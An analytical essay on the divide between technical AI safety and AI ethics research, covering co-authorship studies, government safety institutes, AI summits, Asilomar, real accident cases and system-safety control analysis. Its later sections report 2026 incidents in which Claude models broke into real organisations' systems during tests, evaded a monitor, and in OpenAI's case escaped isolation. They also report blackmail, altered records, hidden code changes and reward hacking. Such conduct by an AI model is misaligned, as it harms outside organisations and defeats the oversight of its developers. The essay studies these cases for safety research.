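Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure such separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences covered machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialised in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI. They kept the 6,442 papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also classified as relevant. They labelled papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They then labelled authors based on their papers.

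Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-author links connected people in the same community. If the authors had paired up at random, about half of the links would still have done so, since the two communities are of similar size. The preference is therefore substantial, but the figure reveals little about people who work in both. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links stayed within safety and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links stayed within ethics. For every link between the communities, there were then about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and

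(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

This matches the overall figure only if the calculation uses just two groups. But 51 per cent of the authors in this network had a mixed label, so the calculation must either omit them or assign each of them to one of the two groups. Either way, the result doesn't show the largest group of authors separately.

Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities, but their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in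 which a few prolific authors connect everybody else.

The distances between authors are better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were within five co-author links of each other, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if labels were assigned at random. The difference is real but smaller than the abstract suggests.

The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where many of the researchers in Ford's article publish. It also measures a divide between safety and ethics rather than between technical and social research. An engineer who invents a mathematical test for bias counts as an ethics researcher, while a political scientist who writes about AI treaties in a law journal does not appear. Surveys of people in both fields would help, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider the existing research on the safety community incomplete, and they found no equivalent for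 AI ethics.

### Whom governments hired

In September 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce reported that it was "hiring technical AI experts into government at start-up speed". Its advisory board drew on AI research and national security. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who direct a research programme on responsible AI, objected that engineers alone had a poor record on safety. Car designers had tested seat belts on dummies built like an average man, which left women less well protected. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, had not ensured that the devices were accurate on darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels.

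Better tests would have revealed both faults, so these examples support using a wider range of test subjects as much as a wider range of experts. Vallor and Luger made a stronger argument about the government's planned summit. One of the summit's aims was to keep advanced AI in line with "our values and intentions", and they asked which technical expert was trained to say whose values those were. The taskforce could have answered that the government already employed plenty of lawyers and economists and was hiring the people it lacked.

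The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate what models can do, such as whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The paper also reports critics' concerns that the institutes might neglect fairness and bias, duplicate the work of other bodies, and be too close to the industry to judge it impartially.

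Araujo and colleagues reasonably defend the narrow remit. They argue that AI affects hospitals, banks and schools in different ways, and that the agencies already overseeing each sector can deal with those effects better than one new body could. Advanced models, however, change so quickly that they need specialists of their own. This division of labour works if the other agencies have the staff and legal powers they need. If they don't, a government may be very good at testing AI models for biological weapons risks but have nobody to investigate a hiring program that rejects women.

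Britain made its institute's remit more explicit in February 2025, when it renamed it the AI Security Institute and stressed that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. In December 2025 the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network's members had met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to allow deeper exchanges with academics and companies. Meeting there was convenient for people already attending NeurIPS, but few trade unionists attend the conference.

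There is much less evidence about how officials find their advisers. Some careers fit the critics' argument. For example, Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and published influential essays on safety forums, and later became head of safety at the American institute's successor. But his technical work also made him an obvious candidate, and his account of gradual failure is partly about institutions. Nobody appears to have studied a larger sample of advisers to see how governments chose them and whom they passed over.

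### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits offer a partial substitute, because governments have published some of the guest lists. Britain held the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. As Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, they wrote that the government had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They thought the agenda focused too much on remote existential risks from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm included workers losing their jobs because of an algorithm and loan applicants being unfairly profiled because of their postcode.

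The official list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) makes the complaint look partly right. It names 46 academic and civil-society bodies and 40 from industry, so companies were not in the majority. It includes the AI Now Institute, which criticises the large technology companies and signed the letter, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. But it includes no trade union, even though the Trades Union Congress, which represents 5.5 million British workers, helped organise the letter.

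At least six organisations on the list were known for concern about catastrophic risk: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. This supports the claim that governments turn to a particular circle. However, several of the six work on policy or make grants, and do little or no research on models. A lawyer in this circle was probably more likely to be invited than a union official outside it, which suggests that connections mattered more than technical skill.

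Critics who were not at Bletchley still had their arguments heard there. Tech Policy Press recalls that Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked during the summit whether explicit deepfake photographs from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* acknowledges that the event was exclusive, but judges that it came closer than any other summit to producing firm government commitments with real requirements for companies, and to bringing supporters of AI face to face with their critics. A small meeting can negotiate a text more easily than a large one.

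Later hosts changed the focus of the summits. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that attendance grew from 100 people at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in India. The Indian summit was the first that people could attend without an invitation.

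Civil-society groups could enter the building but could not attend all of the main discussions. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, pointed out that organisers had excluded them from these discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the large technology companies attended. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room as the last session of the last day. A month earlier, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) had noted in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that hosts consistently reserved the second day of these summits for closed talks between governments and industry.

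The programme had also moved away from technical safety. In a rough keyword count, Tech Policy Press' *India’s AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* found "innovation", "growth" and "infrastructure" throughout the agenda, while "accountability", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of the main sessions. Amnesty International called the involvement of civil society and affected communities "woefully absent".

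Between 2023 and 2026 the summit hosts replaced a programme about the dangers of advanced models with one about investment and development, but unions and rights groups still had little part in the decisions. This is a problem for the claim that the technical framing shuts people out. Governments want things from AI companies, such as data centres and jobs, that civil-society groups can't offer, and this seems a better explanation of who gets into the closed sessions. The framing may still have given the British government a respectable reason for its guest list. The comparison between summits is imperfect because the host countries differ. Tech Policy Press links the small Indian turnout to a wider loss of freedom for rights groups in India.

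### Invitations to other disciplines

Some safety researchers tried early on to bring in other disciplines. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that anyone who wants to train AI on human judgements has to study how humans judge. They focused on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

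In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and if the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge does not need to know about passports in advance, as long as she can follow the argument. If she is easily misled, though, training will produce systems that are good at misleading her. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves a judge's decisions if her ability is above some threshold and makes them worse if it is below.

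Machine-learning researchers are not trained to determine whether real people are above that threshold. Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play the AI systems as well as the judge, so that the experimenters would need no background in machine learning. They hoped for help from psychology, economics, political science and law, and announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists.

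Few jobs for social scientists followed. A computational cognitive scientist who had spent years looking for a place in the field estimated in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* that there were perhaps zero to two a year. These suited people with doctorates who could program and already knew machine learning. One applicant to DeepMind for a job running human experiments reported that the early interviews tested coding and knowledge of neural networks, but not research with human subjects. The estimate is informal and dates from when the field was smaller, but the interviews illustrate how an employer can invite people from another discipline and still select for the usual technical skills.

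The cognitive scientist also found the work unappealing, because it copied AI experiments with human participants and taught little about how people think. This points to a limit in the original invitation, under which social scientists could study whether the judge follows an argument but not choose the judge or the questions for debate. Irving and Askell mostly discussed alignment with a single person's values, because they thought even this was hard. They recognised that people would go on disagreeing, and suggested that a system could then usually do nothing and wait for more human deliberation. But doing nothing is also a decision, and it can leave someone waiting longer for a welfare payment.

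Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the AI safety and AI ethics communities deal with their disagreements: attacking each other, ignoring each other, sharing venues without really talking, and "critical bridging", which means looking for joint work while stating openly where they disagree. They recommend critical bridging, starting with problems that both sides already study. One is interpretability, which ethics researchers want so that people can challenge decisions and safety researchers want so that they can prevent failures. Another is the unreliability of benchmarks.

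As with *Concrete Problems*, researchers can work together without first agreeing on which dangers matter most. But shared problems are, by selection, the ones that safety researchers already recognise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no safety research on how companies use algorithms to manage workers or how people can appeal against automated decisions, so a programme of shared problems would probably leave these out. They acknowledge that compromise can weaken governance and that confrontation is sometimes more useful.

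Roytburg and Miller also recommend shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. They want conference tracks where technical and social scientists must write papers together and reviewers come from both fields. The conference tracks would do more to change who takes part, because they would give social scientists some power over which papers a conference accepts.

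### Containment at Asilomar

Biologists once faced a similar choice about what to discuss and with whom. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier work would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and scientists would postpone the most dangerous experiments.

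The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Historians including Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky have argued that this narrowed a debate about the purposes and control of genetic engineering to one about containment. Biologists were the natural authorities on containment, so the narrowing also left most of the decision to them. Critics of technical AI safety describe the same sequence, in which the definition of a hazard leads to the choice of experts.

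Berg defended the agenda because the participants had only a few days and the laboratory hazard was the immediate problem that scientists themselves had raised. Human genetic engineering was still far off, and he thought society could deal with such questions as they came closer. Events partly supported him. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that built on the Asilomar recommendations, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. A broader agenda might have prevented any agreement. But biological weapons, which the agenda also excluded, were less remote than they seemed, since the Soviet Union was then building a secret programme to engineer germs for war.

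Asilomar is also an imperfect model for AI. The biologists paused their own experiments before there was much of an industry, and a sealed laboratory could contain most of the hazards that worried them. AI companies already had products on the market when governments first met at Bletchley, and a laboratory cannot contain harm from a product in daily use.

Some towns held the wider debate that the organisers had left out. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council halted the riskier experiments, then set up a review board of residents, none of whom worked with the technique. The members included a nurse, an engineer and Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at a nearby university. They spent several months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under somewhat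 stricter conditions than the federal guidelines required, and the council made those conditions law the following month.

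## What do real failures show that the technical framing leaves out?

The residents of Cambridge had to judge a laboratory before anything had gone wrong in it. Accident investigators can study actual failures, and their findings can test the claim in *Concrete Problems* that accidents come from poor design. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases that fitted the definitions of three of the original paper's five research problems, and asked what had gone wrong.

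### Two crashes, a lawsuit and a cancer adviser

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping systems from doing harm while still learning. Companies developing self-driving cars explore on public roads because they need recordings of real traffic to improve their software. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator Uber employed to watch the road was looking at her phone.

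Uber had made some provision for inattentive operators. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards and warn them, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that "they rarely did so". Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause. This slightly overstates the finding. The board's final report named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, which it attributed to the safety culture. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but brought no charges against the company. Kroll and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the larger system.

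In the second crash, on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky, so it neither warned him nor braked. He could have taken over at any moment, so in a narrow sense the car had what researchers call safe interruptibility. But the NTSB found that he relied too much on Autopilot and did not understand its limits, and that Tesla's system for checking his attention by monitoring his contact with the steering wheel did not work well.

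Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem in both crashes was how people interacted with the safety features, rather than whether the features worked. This fits the Uber crash better than the Tesla crash, in which the automatic emergency braking never came on. Inattention can also have a technical remedy, such as a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, but an engineer would not think to add one without first studying how drivers behave after hours of uneventful automation.

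Raji and Dobbe use a lawsuit against Netflix as their example of negative side effects. Netflix had published subscribers' viewing records, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Researchers showed they could identify some of the subscribers, and a group of customers sued. Netflix wanted better recommendations and was getting them, so nobody had specified the wrong objective. The subscribers were in the same position as the neighbour with the vase, and they had some power only because American law protects video records unusually well. Netflix cancelled its next contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt it would have done so otherwise, and point out that worries about screen addiction, which carry less legal risk, have hardly changed what companies do.

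Some harms occur before a system makes any decision. For example, companies pay people low wages to label disturbing images, and collect millions of photos of faces to train facial recognition. A penalty in the objective function cannot reduce these harms, because they come from building the model.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight, where checking a system against its real goal takes too many resources, with a tool based on IBM's Watson that was supposed to recommend cancer treatments. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so Watson worked from official guidelines and published studies, and its advice was often too general to help a doctor. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not adapt quickly. In 2018, American regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular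 mutation based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

Raji and Dobbe present the end of the Houston project as a result of this rigidity. But the hospital had stopped working with IBM by 2017, so a drug approved in 2018 can't have been the reason. No doctor there trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient, so it was a costly disappointment rather than an accident. The case does support the more modest point that machine learning suits only some tasks. Watson did better in genomics, where the data are structured and consistent. Someone has to choose a suitable task before anyone can specify the right objective function for it.

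Raji and Dobbe draw three lessons from these cases:

- Researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, including integration and maintenance, as well as flaws in a system's theoretical design.
- They should check their safety problems against real cases instead of relying on speculation.
- They should consider everyone a system affects, not only what its designer intended, and give those people a meaningful way to dissent.

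The evidence for these lessons is thin. Raji and Dobbe picked cases to fit the definitions, in a workshop paper that they call an initial investigation. Four cases chosen this way can show that organisational causes exist, but not how common they are. Two of the cases also rely on the NTSB, whose investigators routinely examine training and management and so are likely to find fault there. Supporting the claim that investigators "hardly ever" blame a technical malfunction would require a large set of accidents chosen without knowing their causes.

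### Safety as a problem of control

Dobbe's approach comes from system safety, especially the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who treats safety as a problem of control. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes her and a colleague, who attribute accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of safety-related constraints". These constraints can apply to a work schedule as well as to a valve or a program.

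An analyst using Leveson's method starts with the losses that nobody is willing to accept, such as a death, and works backwards to the hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to such a loss. In Uber's case, one hazard was a test car moving through traffic with nobody watching the road. The analyst then maps who controls whom and what each controller needs to know, and asks how each control could be missing, wrong or late. A rough map of the Uber crash has four levels.

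| Controller | What it controls | What it needs to know | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steering and brakes | What is on the road | It did not identify a pedestrian away from a crossing |
| Operator | The software, by taking over | What is on the road | She was looking at her phone |
| Managers | The operators | How operators behave on test drives | They rarely checked |
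| State of Arizona | The company | How the company supervises its tests | The NTSB found its oversight insufficient |

Better software might have saved the woman's life, as *Concrete Problems* would suggest. But even with the same software, a manager who had seen the operator using her phone a week earlier might also have prevented the death. Safety depends on the whole organisation, because each level exists partly to catch the failures of the level below.

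The levels can also fail together. Suppose that a company has three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous event in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same event once in a thousand times. Now suppose that in one week out of twenty the company is rushing to meet a deadline, and each safeguard misses half of the events. With these invented numbers, the share that gets through is

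0.95 × 0.1^3 + 0.05 × 0.5^3 ≈ 0.0072

or about seven times as much. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would bring it down to about 0.0032. Ending the rush would bring it down to 0.001 without any new safeguard, but an engineer who is responsible only for the safeguards has no power over the deadline.

Control also requires a standard, and Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone can't supply one. They distinguish norms that a machine has not yet learned from norms that people have not yet settled. A self-driving car can learn from recordings how much room drivers usually leave a cyclist, but not how much risk a company may impose on pedestrians to improve its software, because there is no agreed answer to observe. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to treat dissent as information about whether a system's specification is acceptable. This is hard because people may still disagree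 after the developers have listened to everyone.

### Did the 2026 safety report answer Dobbe?

In February 2025 Dobbe applied these ideas to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts helped write. He objected that it defined a system too narrowly and defined safety mostly in terms of a model's outputs. He also criticised it for calling harm from malfunctions "unintended", even though developers can foresee many malfunctions that ordinary users can't, and for separating technical measures from organisational ones. He welcomed a passage on system safety but noted that the executive summary left it out.

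The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* answers part of this criticism. Dobbe was one of its informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with him on hazard analysis, was one of its core writers. The report states that risks come from both the model itself and its interactions with people, organisations and institutions. It covers the pressure to release quickly and the harm to outsiders, and it has a section on how societies can withstand failures, including ordinary measures such as offline backups and insurance.

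Some of its evidence supports Dobbe's distinction between a reliable component and a safe system. In one experiment, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Standard benchmarks alone would not have revealed the change, because the models' scores on them stayed about the same.

But the divisions that Dobbe criticised remain. Technical safeguards, company procedures and societal resilience each have their own section, and system safety analysis is one entry in a long table of methods. A malfunction is still defined as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which leaves out accidents in which every part does what it should. The scope is also narrower than in 2025, as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage were dropped, partly because a United Nations panel was going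 to cover such concerns.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also illustrates layered defence with a "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which each slice has holes but the other slices cover them. Kroll and colleagues consider this model outdated because it assumes that failures are random. The report does specify that the layers should be independent, but the same managers often set the budget and deadline for all of them.

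Dobbe's most drastic conclusion was that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argued that a claim about the safety of software means nothing without a context, and that a general-purpose model has no particular context. No edition of a report on general-purpose AI could easily accept this. His argument is good advice for a hospital, which can choose a simpler tool and test it with its own staff. It works less well for dangers that vary little from one setting to another. A model that can teach a novice to make a biological weapon is hazardous wherever somebody runs it, and a tester can discover that ability without studying any particular user.

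### Whose knowledge counts?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* had causes that are already present in the AI industry. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two groups apart.) Organisations misjudge risks, reward the wrong behaviour, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility down to operators. The paper disputes the premise that AI is unlike any earlier technology, which it attributes to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks among others. If that premise were true, the people who build AI would be almost the only experts on its dangers.

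One of their examples is a model that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Black patients spend less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. An alignment researcher would rightly call cost a bad proxy, but seeing why it is bad requires knowing something about unequal access to medicine. These developers missed the problem even though they were worried about bias.

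Kroll and colleagues would therefore count more kinds of people as experts. Maintenance staff notice small irregularities before anyone else, and operators know how a system behaves when things go wrong. They also recommend "curmudgeons", people whose job is to imagine the worst and question claims that a system is safe. In one study of this role, a sociologist was particularly valuable.

Experts need authority as well as recognition. Experiments have found that appointing a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality. Before the *Challenger* launch, several engineers with the right technical knowledge warned that the weather was too cold for the rockets, and managers at NASA and its contractor went ahead anyway. The engineers lacked the authority to stop the launch, so a wider choice of experts would not have helped unless those experts also had a veto.

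Kroll and colleagues have a discipline of their own to promote. If AI resembles a reactor or an aircraft, safety scientists become the natural authorities on it, just as machine-learning researchers do if AI is something new. They also reject questions about the risks of hypothetical future systems, which excludes a subject in advance, much as defining safety as engineering excludes lawyers. AI could share most of its failures with older technology and still have a few new ones.

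### When Claude models left their tests

Several incidents in 2026 are a harder test of both framings, because they involved some of the most capable models at the time. Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can break into computers, using exercises with fictional targets. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during these tests. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

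The first account mainly described organisational failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, called the three cases known by then "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests had misunderstood each other about internet access. More careful checks beforehand, or live monitoring, might have revealed the problem. Anthropic discovered the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure of its own breach prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

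The same partner had built the tests in which all four incidents occurred, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than as four separate model failures. On that reading, the remedy is contracts, inspections and standards for the companies that build tests.

In its September assessment, Anthropic revised its view of the models, finding that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. The researchers changed what the model could see at particular points in the record and reran it from there. The model that worried them most behaved much as before when they made it clearer that the setting was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of that model, shown individual pieces of evidence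 without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

The technical framing explains this behaviour better than the supply chain does. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The tests were the same, so the difference must come from the models. In a separate case that involved no misconfiguration, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

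But the technical framing does not explain why the connection was open or why the first incident, in January, stayed hidden until August. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. A perfectly aligned model would have stopped by itself, but nobody had one. A company that tests models because it doesn't know what they will do can't rely on them to behave well.

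The two explanations may also be linked in the training process. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Some of them rewarded cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. It suspects that flaws these checks missed contributed to the incidents, although it found no single root cause. If Anthropic is right, what Kroll and colleagues call a rush culture was partly responsible for the problem that *Concrete Problems* called reward hacking.

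The sequence of explanations also suggests that a company can find a societal account more comfortable than a technical one. In July the organisational account was the more comfortable one for Anthropic, which sells the models and not the test environments. Car companies once had a similar reason to talk about roads and drivers rather than cars. It took technical research to show that the models were also partly at fault, and Anthropic published that research six weeks after its first account. Most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic, which has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

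Anthropic's remedies cover both the test procedures and the model's behaviour. It now asks partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what it may and may not attack, and to watch the test as it runs. It has also added tests for reckless behaviour and expanded its alignment training. A regulator could already require the procedures for partners, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the added tests and training will work.

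### Do weak systems predict strong ones?

Defenders of the technical framing can reply that the older cases are a poor guide to the future. The Tesla could not tell a truck from the sky, and Watson could not take account of a new drug, but better technology removes faults like these. The remaining danger may come from systems that understand their surroundings well and do harm anyway, and that might try to convince inspectors they are safe. Organisations have little experience of controlling such systems.

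The incidents of 2026 give this reply some support. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its three main incidents, one model's written reasoning led a monitor to conclude that the setting was simulated and that no real harm could follow. In the breach that OpenAI disclosed in July, its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, so even a correctly configured environment is not always enough.

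But ordinary precautions still matter when systems are capable. The Claude models got out of their tests through a connection that somebody had forgotten to close, and Anthropic reported that the three models it first examined used only basic techniques once outside. A much weaker model might have done nothing with the same connection. The same organisational lapses therefore become more dangerous as models improve, which is a reason to take system safety more seriously.

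The reply is strongest against Raji and Dobbe's advice to learn from real cases. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study one crash and prevent the next, but that method works only if people survive to investigate the accident. Bostrom feared a failure that would allow no second attempt. Researchers can study such a failure only through simulations and smaller incidents. But in Anthropic's simulation of the most serious incident, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were not real, so the result is a poor guide to what they would do on the open internet.

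## Does the technical problem have to be solved first?

When a system safety analyst finds that a control is missing, somebody can usually supply it, such as a camera that watches the driver or a manager who checks on the operators. Nobody knows how to supply a dependable control for a machine much more capable than people. Defenders of technical research see this as a reason to put it ahead of institutional reform. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

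1. Institutions can make developers use a method of control only if the method exists.
2. No such method exists yet for machines far more capable than people.
3. Without one, even careful companies under good laws would lose control of these machines.
4. Somebody will build them sooner or later.
5. Technical research on control is therefore necessary.

Institutions could also ban the machines altogether, which MIRI has wanted since its move to policy. The fourth premise, which rules out a ban, is a claim about politics, so even the case for technical research depends partly on a judgement about what institutions can do.

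The first premise is too strong, because a law can require a result and leave companies to find the method. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent within a few years, before they had a device ready to do it. They won extensions, but from 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. The law worked because inspectors could measure exhaust emissions. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a very capable machine will still behave well when it is not being tested. Institutions may be able to manage for a while without a method of control, but they need a way to check whether companies have found one.

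### From "necessary" to "first"

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, gave a useful summary of the problem in a comment on a March 2025 essay by Stephen Casper. To avoid extinction, he wrote, people must either never build superintelligence, or both work out adequate safety practices and ensure that the relevant parties follow them. Let *a* be the chance that nobody ever builds it, *b* the chance that adequate practices exist in time, and *c* the chance that developers follow them if they do. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then

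*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b* × *c*

Suppose that *a* is 0, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.6, which gives 12 per cent. Research that raises *b* to 0.3 brings the total to 18 per cent, while better enforcement that raises *c* to 0.7 brings it to 14. If *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.2, the same increase in *c* brings the larger gain. Safety practices and compliance are equally necessary in both cases, so we can't tell from their necessity which deserves more effort. Nor can we tell which should come first, since the product is the same whichever factor improves first.

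Defenders of technical research need further premises to conclude that it should come first or get the most resources. One is that few people can do technical research. Like MIRI's comparative advantage in 2013, this is a reason for particular people to do technical work, but it doesn't show where the money should go. Another commenter under the essay worked on technical safety for this reason, but said that almost all of his donations went to AI governance.

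Long lead times would be a better reason to start technical research early. If a method of control takes twenty years to develop and a law takes two, the research has to begin first. But political change can be slow too. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, pointed out that scientists had agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years without an adequate response, and that AI safety did not yet have even a scientific consensus. He concluded that the work was "very behind schedule".

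Technical research could also deserve priority because others neglect it. This was a good argument in 2013, when hardly anyone worked on controlling advanced AI. By 2025, technical safety employed somewhat more people than governance and advocacy, by McAleese's count, and companies had commercial reasons to pay for some of the technical work. Companies have much less reason to study methods that only matter for AI systems that don't exist yet, so part of the technical problem may still be neglected even though the field as a whole is not.

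### How open is the technical problem?

Experiments at Anthropic bear on the premise that nobody has a dependable method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why earlier Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reading a company's emails learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him.

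Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These looked much less like the test but worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

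Training on the advice also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated audit, whereas training on the dilemmas themselves had not. This difference matters more than the scores because a method of controlling future machines has to work in situations that nobody has tested. But a model can learn to pass one test and still misbehave elsewhere. If a regulator set a pass mark on a published test, companies could meet it this way and make the remaining problems harder to find.

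Other work from 2026 shows how unsettled the science is. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. In a follow-up to the blackmail tests, Anthropic searched for misbehaviour in new simulated workplaces and found it in models from several developers. Agents altered records, for instance, or hid a code change.

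In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Checking a model's behaviour is also getting harder, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, but it has shifted much of its effort to more immediate problems, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

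Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the earlier result. Kutasov and colleagues found a kind of training that carried over to several tests, but said they did not fully understand why some of their methods worked. They also wrote that aligning superintelligent models was still unsolved, and that their audits could not rule out catastrophic action by current models.

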